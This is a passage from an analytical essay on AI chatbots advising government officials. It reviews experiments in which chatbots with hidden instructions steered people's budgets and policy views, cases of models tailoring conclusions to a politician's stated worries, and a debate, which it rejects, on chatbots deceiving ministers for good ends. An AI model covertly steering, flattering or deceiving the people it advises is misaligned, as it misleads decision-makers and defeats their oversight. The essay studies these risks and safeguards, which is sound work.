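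Other reactions were weaker than critics of nudging might expect. When people only read descriptions of policies, they tend to prefer the overt ones. For example, they supported informing employees about a basic medical plan more than enrolling them in it by default. But when people made a choice themselves, disclosure usually did not affect how satisfied they were or how free they felt. One team found that advance disclosure made people feel more deceived, but did not replicate the effect in a later study.

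These findings support the official's critics on the direction of the effect but don't establish its size. The earlier calculation assumed that a minister who caught her would accept far fewer of her open arguments, but nobody has measured such a fall among ministers. Participants in the experiments had little at stake, usually dealt with the researchers only once and couldn't dismiss them. A minister works with his officials for months or years and answers to the legislature for what they tell him, so he has more reason to be angry and more ways to act on it. He also has more reason to forgive the official if she has served him well and is hard to replace.

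The experiments can't show whether his distrust would spread to other officials either, the effect Tomasik and others fear most. Participants judged the person behind one nudge, and nobody asked whether they then believed the next expert less. Testing this on real ministers would mean deceiving them about real decisions and then telling them so, which few governments would allow. Researchers could more easily give serving politicians a note, reveal that it left out a fact they cared about, and then measure how much they discount a second note by a different official.

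## What experiments and records show about AI advice to government

Suppose the official asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT to draft her note on the speed limit, and the draft leaves out the late buses. The omission might be unintended slant, because the road-safety reports the chatbot was trained on rarely mention buses. The official might have caused it by asking for "the case for 30". Or somebody might be steering her on purpose, by giving the chatbot hidden instructions to favour lower limits. The minister would read the same note in each case, but each cause would need a different remedy.

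Researchers can study deliberate steering directly, because they can create it in an experiment by writing the hidden instructions themselves.

### Chatbots with a hidden side

In an early test, reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each participant drafted a budget, discussed it with a chatbot, and then set a final one. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now far out of date. For some participants, the researchers added a hidden instruction to each message that made the chatbot's replies liberal or conservative. Others used a neutral version.

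Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave more to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal version took 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 to education. These conversations could be as short as three messages. In a budget of €100 million, the Democrats' change would reduce education funding by €5.7 million.

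The participants also gave opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About four-fifths began by asking the chatbot what the subject was. The chatbot's partisan versions often moved their opinions too, even against their own party's usual position. People who noticed the bias moved about as much as people who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, but this is a correlation and may reflect other differences between them and the rest.

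Later experiments used stronger models and many more people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, made by Google DeepMind, where the researchers work. Their 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India, and 3,603 of them did tasks about public policy. One US task was about whether local police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public places.

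Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. Two groups then exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The instructions for one group also called for manipulative tactics. Those for the other group gave only the goal and barred the model from inventing facts or deceiving the participant. A third group did not use AI and instead read six cards with arguments for one side.

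| | Told to manipulate | Given only a hidden goal | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Others who moved at least halfway to full agreement | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| People who agreed to sign a petition for that side | 40% | 39% | 34% |

Both versions of the model persuaded people more often than the cards did. The differences between the two versions in the last three rows could easily be due to chance, so manipulative tactics seem to have added little. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of opinion, although other tactics, such as blaming an outside group, were associated with larger ones.

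The model with only a hidden goal resembles the official who covertly frames her note, because it pursued a decision without disclosing it and its instructions ruled out the cruder forms of dishonesty. It used manipulative tactics less than a third as often as the other version, but this count misses most of what covert framing involves. The researchers looked for eight tactics, including false urgency, social pressure and false promises. These did not include leaving out a relevant fact or choosing a flattering baseline, so a chatbot could leave out the buses in every conversation and score zero. The count is also rough, because it was made by another AI model that agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of hard cases.

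Participants in the policy tasks also rated whether the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". On a scale from 1 to 5, the version with only a hidden goal scored 3.7 and the manipulative version scored 3.5. Many people evidently thought they had received balanced advice from a chatbot instructed to take a side.

Other research helps explain how chatbots persuade people without obvious manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, in which the amount of factual material in a chatbot's messages affected persuasion more than tailoring them to the reader or using a bigger model. Lin and colleagues similarly found that chatbots persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland mainly with relevant facts and evidence. Facts can still mislead people if the chatbot selects them unfairly.

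The Google DeepMind experiment measures what a one-sided conversation adds to one-sided reading, rather than the whole effect of slant, because the cards were one-sided too. That added effect varied a great deal by subject. The model was much more effective than the cards at changing how people would invest money, but in one of the health comparisons the version with a hidden goal did worse than the cards. A result about facial recognition may therefore be a poor guide to results about speed limits.

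### Labelling manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether people resist a chatbot's steering when they can see what it is doing. They had 488 American adults ask a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim for everyday advice. If somebody asked about managing money, for example, it might push them towards high-risk decisions.

About half the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on labels marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking a label showed the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it.

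Disclosure had a much larger effect here than in most of the nudge experiments, perhaps because DISARM revealed aims that would hurt people, while the nudges mostly served goals people approved of.

The labels also helped people more than noticing bias helped the pretend mayors. Someone who senses that a chatbot leans to the right still has to work out which of its points to discount, while DISARM showed people which by attaching its explanation to a particular phrase. Even so, about 40% of the messages from people with the labels continued the conversation without resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

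A minister could not use DISARM as it stands, because its labels came from the chatbot. Before writing each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic and aim it would use, and the interface displayed that record. A company secretly steering a government would be unlikely to provide that record. The researchers also had an AI model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, and two of them labelled the same 100 replies by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers agreed with each other at between 0.35 and 0.49, and the model agreed with them at 0.11 or less.

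Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether labels would put people off an honest one. That matters if the labels are often wrong, because a minister who sees warnings on every other paragraph may ignore them all or reject good advice along with bad.

### Where AI advice corrected mistakes

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that began inside the British government. In the trial, 3,793 adults in the UK and the US answered questions designed to provoke well-known errors of judgment. One group had no AI, a second could consult an assistant built on Google's Gemini, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth had to consult a version that encouraged them to reflect instead of giving them answers. Neither version had been secretly told to take a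 side.

BIT measured each error by giving people two versions of a question that differed in a detail they should have ignored. The gap between their answers shows how far the detail influenced them:

| Error | Gap without AI | Gap when people had to consult AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a worse meeting room because they had already paid for it | 29 points | 16 points |
| Switching to a worse route because the better one had failed once | 32 points | 10 points |
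| Basing an estimate of daily births on a random number | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

In government, these errors may lead a minister to keep funding a failing project because of what it has already cost, or to drop a sound policy after one piece of bad luck. The result on births is weaker evidence of correcting bad reasoning, because the assistant could probably just supply the true figure of about 9,900.

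After BIT took the assistant away, people who had used it did no better than the others on new questions about two of the errors. Simply offering the assistant did not significantly reduce the error about the meeting room, so a tool that officials can ignore may not help them much.

The assistant also made one error worse, the one most like option rigging. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive one that included the print edition. Some also saw a decoy, which offered the print edition alone for the same price as both together. Nobody should want the decoy, but it can make the more expensive subscription look like a bargain. Among people without AI, the decoy shifted choices no more than chance would predict. Among those who had to consult the assistant, it made the more expensive subscription more popular.

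In BIT's test, the assistant correctly explained that the decoy pushes people towards the more expensive subscription, then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice because it was better than the decoy. Without the decoy, the assistant warned people against the same subscription as a pricing trick. A minister who asks a chatbot whether a list of options is rigged might likewise get an accurate explanation of the trick and a recommendation influenced by it.

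BIT's figures need some caution because many people in the groups using the AI assistant dropped out. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the assistant and 65% of those with the reflective version. The people who stayed may have been more patient or careful than those who left, which would make the assistant look better than it is.

None of these four experiments tested serving ministers, legislators or officials. The closest they came was asking members of the public to play a mayor. A real mayor knows her city's budget, has staff who can object, and has to defend the result, but she may have little time to read the chatbot's answer. Experience alone is unlikely to protect her from framing, since the wording of the disease question still swayed World Bank and DfID staff.

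### Chatbots in government offices

Officials have used these tools on a large scale. The UK government built its own chatbot, Redbox, which could summarise documents and present the results as a Cabinet note. Redbox had more than 1,000 early users across two departments, according to *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Marsh (2026) reports in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* that by summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users, who sent it 30,000 messages a week. Marsh is a former UK official who leads technical research at AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI.

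By October 2025 the government was closing Redbox, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat at no extra charge. The Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice had arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT. Anyone who had measured Redbox's slant that summer would have had to repeat the work on several other products.

These numbers measure how often officials used the tools but not what they asked. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He said he gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. AlgorithmWatch then asked his ministry for the prompts he had written in his official capacity. The ministry replied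 that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister.

Both statements could be true if the ministry counts this as private thinking. But Marsh doubts that a digital minister's thinking about policy could fall outside his job, and he is surely right. An adviser who spent an hour a day helping a minister organise his ideas would influence him considerably, and people would expect some record of the advice.

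In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. Most of the seven prompts were mundane, including a request for podcasts he might appear on. One asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The question is reasonable, but it assumes that they are slow, and a chatbot that answers it directly will supply reasons without checking whether they are. The government rejected later requests for more prompts as "vexatious".

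The most striking but least certain example of possible AI influence is the set of tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind the tariffs and found that several chatbots suggested the same one for correcting trade deficits. Marsh admits that the connection can't be proven, since an official could have thought of such a simple formula without help. The chatbots also warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks, so if officials did take it from a chatbot, they left out the caveats themselves.

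### What ministers can find out for themselves

A minister with a chatbot depends less on his officials. The Institute for Government expects such tools to help ministers learn about a subject faster, and so to weaken officials' control over what ministers know. The minister who received the note on speed limits could ask a chatbot whether lower limits had delayed buses anywhere, and then ask the official why she hadn't mentioned it. This would be one of the best protections against covert framing, because it would take him almost no effort.

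This check would work only if somebody had written the delays down where the chatbot could find them. The Institute thinks that policymakers will increasingly add value by knowing things that are not written down, such as how hospital staff get round the rules. If the official learned about the buses from a phone call to the town, the minister's chatbot couldn't help him. He might even trust her note more after checking it and finding nothing wrong.

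Chatbots may also make honest advice harder to give. The Institute worries that ministers will become too attached to superficial talking points, and that their private offices will be less able to decide what ministers see first. A minister who has read one paragraph about bus delays may give the delays even more weight than the official feared.

The Institute also describes how slant could reach a minister without anyone intending it. An official asks a model for a first draft, and the draft implicitly ranks some political principles above others. If she doesn't notice, she passes on a recommendation that conflicts with her minister's values. Senior officials normally catch this by asking how she reached her conclusion, but she may be unable to answer if the model wrote the argument. Junior officials have traditionally learned a subject by gathering and summarising the evidence, so giving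 that work to a model may leave fewer people able to spot what is missing.

### What a prompt can add

Guides for officials often advise giving a chatbot context, such as which minister a briefing is for. Marsh and his co-author, Michele Loi, tested how such details affect the answer. In one test, a model had to help a policy analyst reply to two emails before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left Social Democrat, and the other from that of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right Christian Democrat. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported.

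The reply to Esken's office concluded that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Merz's office concluded that it favoured caution about regulation, both with medium confidence. The conclusion reversed even though both emails included a request for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty.

The emails differed in the worries they expressed as well as in the politician they named. Esken's office said it worried that large companies would entrench their power without robust rules, and Merz's said it worried that sweeping rules would burden companies and raise barriers to entry. Marsh presents the result as the effect of switching the politician, but the model may have responded to the worries, the names, or both. A cleaner test would have changed only the name.

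Schroeder's framework would let an adviser tell one office more about market power and the other more about the cost of compliance, but not tell them different things about which side the evidence supports. The model did tell them different things about this, which gave each office a reason to believe that the evidence supported its side.

An official who types "this is for a minister who worries about late buses" might therefore get a draft that overstates the evidence against the lower limit. This slant would be the opposite of her own covert framing, since it would confirm what the minister already thought. He would probably find it harder to notice, because people seldom question advice that agrees with them.

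Another test changed only the stated source of an argument. The researchers asked the model to rate, from 0 to 1, an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. It scored 0.78 when they attributed it to an economics institute at a Zurich university, and 0.58 when they attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model's explanation was that such a group was very unlikely to hold this view.

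The model rated a pro-nuclear argument lower when it was attributed to an anti-nuclear group, although the wording was the same. Marsh points out that many people would draw the opposite conclusion, because an argument that persuades even its usual opponents may be unusually strong. The model had some reason to be suspicious, since the statement might be a misquotation, but it had been asked how strong the argument was. An official who asked for such a rating would have no reason to expect the source's reputation to lower it in this way.

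These tests were small, and the researchers chose the prompts themselves because they could not get real ones from officials. They wanted to find out what could happen and did not try to measure how often it does. In some of their other tests, similar changes made no difference, or the reply identified the question as a request to support a presumption.

### What the model and the method add

Slant can also arise when two officials type the same prompt into different chatbots. For *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues gave several models the same policy documents and instructions. One document was the Biden administration's rule, later revoked by the Trump administration, on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described it as a national security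 measure. When the models were given a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, but Grok still treated it mainly as a rule about exports.

The same pattern appeared across 91 policies and another 883 documents. For more than a third of the policies, Grok put over 80% of the weight on one of five themes, such as national security or civil rights. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several goals in a policy. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved more like Grok and tended to give zero to themes they treated as irrelevant.

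Carvão and colleagues don't claim to know why the models differ. The cause could be their training data, later adjustments, hidden instructions from the companies that run them, or ordinary variation between runs, and it could change with the next update. Such a difference can matter even if nobody intended it. An official who used Grok to summarise the export rule could easily have written a briefing that left out the audits, and her minister would have had no reason to ask about them.

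It is less clear which model assesses policies best. The researchers compared the commercial models with one they had calibrated against expert-informed guidelines, and a model calibrated this way can spread its scores across many themes. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), such a model gives the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, about 50 for antitrust and between 39 and 46 for each of four other themes. By comparison, any model that concentrates on a law's main purpose will seem to miss something. The criticism of Grok is still fair for the export rule, since the safeguards were in the text and the checklist included a question about them.

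Officials make further choices when they decide how to use a model. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, presents a study by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. They looked for the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI in four ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents and labelled passages | The deepest analysis, including assumptions that the documents left unstated |
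| A statistical program looked for words that occur together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them |
| Analysts worked with a customised version of GPT-4 | 713 labels with quotations, which the analysts grouped into 12 themes |
| A script sent each document to a GPT model automatically | 473 labels with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to 9 |

The script still required somebody to decide how to merge 57 themes into nine, although it looks the most neutral of these because no analyst chose what to extract from each document. In Turobov and Coyle's view, whoever writes the rules for merging decides which themes exist. Deciding whether to group the cancers in a table of diseases raises the same problem. If the rules put "costs for poor countries" under "international cooperation", a minister who reads only the nine headings will not see that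 the documents cover those costs.

All four methods found the same core subjects, including human rights, security and sustainable development, so a minister would have learned the main points from any of them. The methods differed in depth, cost and how easily somebody could check the result. Turobov and Coyle found no technical way to choose between them. They recommend that analysts normally develop the themes themselves and use a model to label passages, following a written protocol, and that an accountable official approve the method.

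### Which kinds of slant anyone has seen in government

These records show that ministers and officials use chatbots to summarise evidence and develop ideas, but they contain much less information about slant. Marsh tested invented prompts, and the vendor comparison and the Cambridge study analysed public documents. All three found that models, methods or prompts can change an analysis in ways that a busy official might miss, so unintended slant and slant from prompts very probably occur in government too. But none of the three measured either kind in advice that a minister had received.

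Nor do they report a case in which somebody secretly set up a government's AI tool to favour a policy. The evidence that this is possible comes from experiments on the public. The lack of known cases is little reassurance, because hardly anyone is in a position to find one. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, a hidden instruction was enough to shift the budgets set by people playing mayor. A minister can't see the hidden instructions in a commercial chatbot, and outsiders can rarely see even the prompts he types.

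Government rules would do little to reveal covert framing either. The UK's guidance tells officials to keep meaningful human control and to review and validate what an AI tool produces. The official could follow this guidance by checking every fact in the draft, and the draft would still leave out the late buses. Marsh argues that officials need to ask whose choices a draft reflects as well as whether it is accurate. He supports existing advice to try several prompts for the same task. He also wants departments to compare AI use across many officials, because people who put similar questions to similar chatbots may get the same skewed answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

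Carvão and colleagues recommend that agencies record which model and version they use, how they prompt it and what checks they make. With those records, an auditor could repeat the official's request for a note on speed limits, once with a different minister's name and once with another company's model, and see whether the buses appeared in each note.

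## How opacity and scale change the moral question for AI tools

Suppose an auditor repeats the official's request for a note on speed limits, and the chatbot leaves out the late buses nearly every time. She has found a slant towards the lower limit, but she still can't tell whether anybody wronged the minister or whom he should blame.

### Who the covert adviser is

The answer depends on where the slant came from:

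| Source of the slant | Who answers for it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| The developer secretly built or instructed the model to favour lower limits | The developer | Covert framing of every note on the subject |
| The department set up the tool to put road deaths first | Whoever approved the settings | Covert framing, unless ministers knew about the settings |
| The official asked for "the case for 30" and passed off the draft as neutral | The official | Covert framing, with the chatbot as her ghostwriter |
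| The model learned from reports that rarely mention buses, and nobody noticed | The developer and the department | Failing to check |
| The model pursued an aim that nobody gave it | Disputed | Disputed |

More than one of these may apply to the same note. The official can't see the developer's instructions, and the developer has never heard of the minister, so each can honestly claim to have played only a small part.

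In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines that AlgorithmWatch issued in June 2026, Helming and Marsh tell departments to name one owner for each piece of work that a chatbot might influence. The owner must be able to explain and defend how the chatbot influenced it. This gives the minister somebody to question, but it would be unfair to blame the owner for an instruction that the developer hid from them. The owner can answer for what they accepted and what they failed to check.

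The system itself could arguably be the covert adviser. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes deception and manipulation by Claude as unethical. Whether a model can act wrongly at all is contested. Even if it can, blaming it does little for the minister, because a legislative committee can hold to account the people who released the model and those who chose to rely on it, but not the model itself.

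Unintended slant is not manipulation on any account that requires an intention. Anthropic takes this view too, since it defines both deception and manipulation as attempts to influence what someone believes or does. The minister has been badly served, but "betrayed" is the wrong word because nobody had a hidden purpose. Chappell's concept of misdirection fits better because it covers careless speakers.

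That changes once somebody knows about the slant. If the head of the department reads the audit, likes lower limits and quietly leaves the tool as it is, she is using the slant to produce a decision and hiding that she does so. This makes her a covert adviser, even though she wrote none of the advice. It also gives her a reason not to commission the audit at all, much like the adviser in Pei's model who avoids learning anything she would have to hide, so somebody else should decide what to test.

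### Asking a model for its reasons

A minister who wonders about the buses can question the official. She may lie, but he can press her, talk to her colleagues and reread her earlier notes, and she risks her job if her story proves false. Even an honest answer isn't fully reliable, because people often don't know what swayed them. The World Bank staff who chose differently when a question mentioned deaths would probably have given other reasons.

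A chatbot's answer to the same question is weaker evidence. The chatbot writes a new passage that reads like an explanation but may not describe what produced the omission. In BIT's trial, the assistant explained the decoy correctly and then made a recommendation that relied on it. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, but this is an aim, and a minister can't treat it as a finding.

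Testing can replace some of the questioning because a model, unlike an official, won't remember earlier requests made in separate sessions. Somebody can give it a thousand versions of the same request, changing one detail each time. If it leaves out the buses in 30% of its drafts, a single draft has a 70% chance of not showing the problem, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten drafts will.

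Comparing repeated drafts won't reveal that the model leaves out the bus delays if it does so every time, and ten matching drafts may even look reassuring. To catch a constant slant, the tester needs to know the right answer in advance. She could give the model twenty documents, one of which describes the bus delays, and count how often its summaries mention them.

Tests like these show what changes a draft, which is often all the minister needs to know, but not why. They also cover only the subjects someone thought to test. A developer who wanted to influence only road pricing could sell a tool that passed every test on speed limits.

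### One slant in a hundred offices

Imagine that a hundred towns each have about €10 million to spend on road safety. In each town, slanted advice moves the budget away from what a fully informed council would choose, typically by 10%, or €1 million. The advice is as likely to lower spending as to raise it.

If every town has its own adviser and their slants are independent, many of the slants cancel out. The typical size of a sum of independent errors grows only with the square root of their number, so the hundred budgets together are off by about √100 × €1 million, or €10 million out of €1 billion, which is an average slant of about 1%. If all the towns use one model with a slant of 10%, nothing cancels and the total is off by €100 million, or 10%.

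Each town is served equally badly in both cases. Cancellation helps when the decisions combine into a total, such as national spending, and when towns can learn from each other. A council whose neighbours all made different choices has a reason to ask why. With a shared model, the neighbours made the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation. An advantage of the shared model is that somebody who finds its slant can correct a hundred offices at once.

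Human advisers are never fully independent, since many of them went to the same universities and read the same journals. If *r* is the correlation between any two slants and *n* is the number of separate advisers or models, the typical average slant is 10 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). This gives:

| Arrangement | Typical average slant |
|---|---|
| 100 independent advisers | 1% |
| 100 advisers with a correlation of 0.1 | 3.3% |
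| Offices split evenly among four independent models | 5% |
| Offices split evenly among four models with a correlation of 0.5 | 7.9% |
| One model | 10% |

A small correlation among human advisers more than triples their average slant, so a shared model should probably be compared with a human average nearer 3% than 1%. With rival models, some of the slant cancels out, but only to the extent that the models err differently. At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred models would leave an average slant of about 7%. Rival companies train their models on much of the same text, which suggests a fairly high correlation, although Carvão and colleagues found that Grok read many policies differently from ChatGPT and Claude.

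Human review can also help. Suppose that reviewers remove half of the model's 10% slant and add independent leans of their own, typically of 5%. Their own leans nearly cancel out, leaving an average slant of about 5%. Reviewers who check only the facts would leave all 10%. Such reviewers may be common, because Marsh cites research on "automation bias", in which people accept a system's findings too readily or stop looking for what it missed.

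Scale also makes secrecy harder to keep. If the steering in each note has a 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that someone notices it in at least one of a hundred notes is 63%, and that discovery would cast doubt on the other 99. Christiano's rule of choosing as though everyone will know is therefore close to realistic for a model used in a hundred offices. Anthropic reasons similarly. It describes Claude's responses as more like policies than individual choices, and warns that dishonesty that seems justified in one conversation could badly damage trust in all of them.

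### Letting an AI steer towards good outcomes

The case for well-meant steering by an AI starts with how people make policy without it. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls that he more than once watched four men from the same school invent a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, to be announced the next morning.

Her main example of failure is a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service that the UK's Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry paid 21 companies by results, although data on reoffending took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute it to a particular company. There was no pilot, and probation staff objected. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in benefits, but reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

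Gilbert argues for using AI in policymaking, not for letting it deceive ministers, but a defender of steering could build on her account. The defender could say that any summary of the probation plan has to put something first, and that a capable model might have foreseen the failure and would have had no career to protect. Open objections had not stopped the reform. If putting the forecast benefits on page nine would have done so, it is hard to see what the public gained from a summary that put them on page one.

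Some framing is unavoidable, but that is a weaker defence of covert framing for a chatbot than for a person. A hurried official may have time to write only one version of a note, while a chatbot can write two in seconds and state which decision it favours. The minister's attention is still limited, but one sentence disclosing a preference takes up little of it.

Steering covertly on a claim to better judgment is also riskier when every office uses the same model. In the earlier calculation, an adviser who is right 40% of the time loses 6 per decision by steering covertly. Among a hundred officials of mixed ability, the better ones' gains would offset some of the others' losses, but a model that is right 40% of the time would lose 600 over one decision in each of a hundred offices.

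Like an official, a model would need a checked track record, but if it secretly persuades every town to lower its speed limit, no town is left to show what would have happened at 50. Somebody also has to weigh lives against bus delays, and with a commercial model that would mostly be the developer. OpenAI's own *Collective alignment* (2025) holds that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company surveyed over 1,000 people and changed some of its rules in response, but that doesn't give it a mandate from the minister's voters.

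A chatbot can also disagree openly without risking a promotion, which an official may fear losing if she tells the minister he is wrong. If the chatbot's judgment really is better, it should usually be able to give better reasons, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that chatbots change minds largely by supplying facts. It is therefore harder to believe that open argument would fail for a chatbot than for an official, though the probation reform shows that open argument can fail.

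OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects benevolent steering for a related reason. Benefiting humanity is the company's mission, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. The company added a section called "No other objectives" to its rules in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Anthropic does want Claude to have good values of its own, but also a strong presumption in favour of conventional behaviour. A commenter on LessWrong's *Claude's new constitution* reports a worry that, under this approach, a model with long-term goals may more easily conclude that it has to subvert human oversight for the greater good.

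Either approach can mislead the minister. A model that simply follows orders will write the official's slanted note for her. A model with its own values might refuse, but it might also decide that the minister is better off not hearing about the buses.

The best reply concerns emergencies, such as the case of the minister who wants the police to fire on a peaceful crowd. If an official may leave out the report about thrown bottles, it seems arbitrary to deny the same excuse to a chatbot that summarises the reports in her place.

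Anthropic discusses a similar case, in which Claude finds evidence during a task that the business using it is committing a massive fraud. Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue, and to avoid drastic action on its own. Claude may not know the context and often can't check its evidence or consult anyone. Somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke it, and a mistake could recur across many conversations. The same reasons apply to the case of the crowd. Once people learned that a chatbot would deceive a minister to prevent a massacre, anyone who wanted him deceived would have a reason to make up the threat of a massacre.

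The chatbot could still put the peaceful reports first, warn the minister plainly that people would die, and refuse to draft the order. If all of that failed, a rule against deception would lead to deaths. Anthropic openly accepts losses of this kind for its few absolute prohibitions because it values predictability more, and it wants honesty to work almost like one of those prohibitions. This seems right while nobody can verify a model's judgment in such cases, but it would be harder to defend if a model had a long and independently checked record. Even then, somebody would need a log of the conversation, because a chatbot cannot admit to the deception after its session ends, as the official could once the crowd had gone home.

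### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic forbids Claude from doing what the official did. The constitution rules out hidden agendas, and its list of ways to create a false impression includes "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis". It also has a test much like Breakey's sunlight test, under which influence is suspect if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it or would expect the person to be upset to learn of it.

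An AI tool's duty to volunteer information is weaker than its duty not to mislead, and other considerations can outweigh it, including the business reasons of whoever runs the tool. A chatbot breaks the rules if it leaves out the buses to mislead the minister, but it may not if it leaves them out because they seem unhelpful, even though the two drafts would look identical.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, said models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". The company published a major revision on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be transparent about what they know and help users make their own decisions. The blogger thezvi compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy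 and practice.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what a person seems to want to hear. In Marsh's test with the two German politicians' offices, a model seems to have done just that. The Spec does let a model use priorities that someone has already mentioned, such as predictable hours when comparing job offers, if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. A briefing that began "I have put bus delays first because you said they matter to you" would follow this rule and also satisfy Schroeder.

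Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on politics, avoid loaded terms and represent several views where there is no consensus. Businesses and departments that build on Claude can have it write one-sided material instead, for instance for debate practice.

These defaults mainly protect the user, who in government is often an official, while the minister only reads the result. The official can legitimately ask for a one-sided draft, but she can then delete the caveats and present it to the minister as neutral. According to Anthropic, Claude's honesty rules cover only its own assertions, and its rules on harm determine whether it may help a user deceive someone else. But Claude can't tell from a request for "the case for 30" how the official plans to use the draft.

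Outsiders can check compliance only in part. OpenAI has tested its own models against the Spec and reports overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures predate the October revision. They also cover the whole document, so they don't measure how often a model slants a policy summary. CNA reports that OpenAI also admits its current models don't fully reflect the new text. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude and promises to publish the discrepancies. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic concedes that specific rules make behaviour more predictable and testable, but it still relies mostly on judgment. A tester can check whether a summary lists every cost much more easily than whether it is "balanced where relevant".

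It may also be unclear which rules apply. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a department should ask about the version it is buying. OpenAI has pledged not to use hidden system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, but that pledge doesn't bind a department that builds its own tool on an OpenAI model. A commenter on *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* says a published spec offers little assurance unless the company commits to keeping it complete and to covering the models it uses internally, perhaps for lobbying.

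### Which safeguard catches which failure

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner and a separate checker | Everyone assuming that somebody else had checked | A slant that owner and checker share |
| Logged prompts | An official who asked for one side and hid it | Hidden instructions, and slant in answers to neutral prompts |
| Repeating the request for a different reader, or with sources removed | A draft that flatters its reader or judges an argument by its author | An omission that happens every time |
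| A second model | A slant peculiar to one model | A slant both models share |
| Disclosing that a chatbot helped | A minister's belief that a person did all the work | Almost everything else |

Helming and Marsh use an invented scene to show how the first three might work together. An official called Alex has to brief a minister on traffic congestion. Before opening a chatbot, he lists the people affected and what they want, and he later marks anything he added to the list after using the chatbot. His first prompt asks for the best approach, and the chatbot recommends charging drivers. When he adds a concern for commuters on low incomes, it recommends public transport. Both answers are defensible, but by comparing them he sees that "best" meant "most efficient" in the first.

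Alex's list is the most useful part. If the official had written down "bus passengers" after her phone call to the trial town, she could have seen that they were missing from the draft, even though no model had been given text about them. The list works only if she wants to find the omission, because if she meant to hide the bus passengers, she would leave them off the list too. Only a checker with independent knowledge would then notice.

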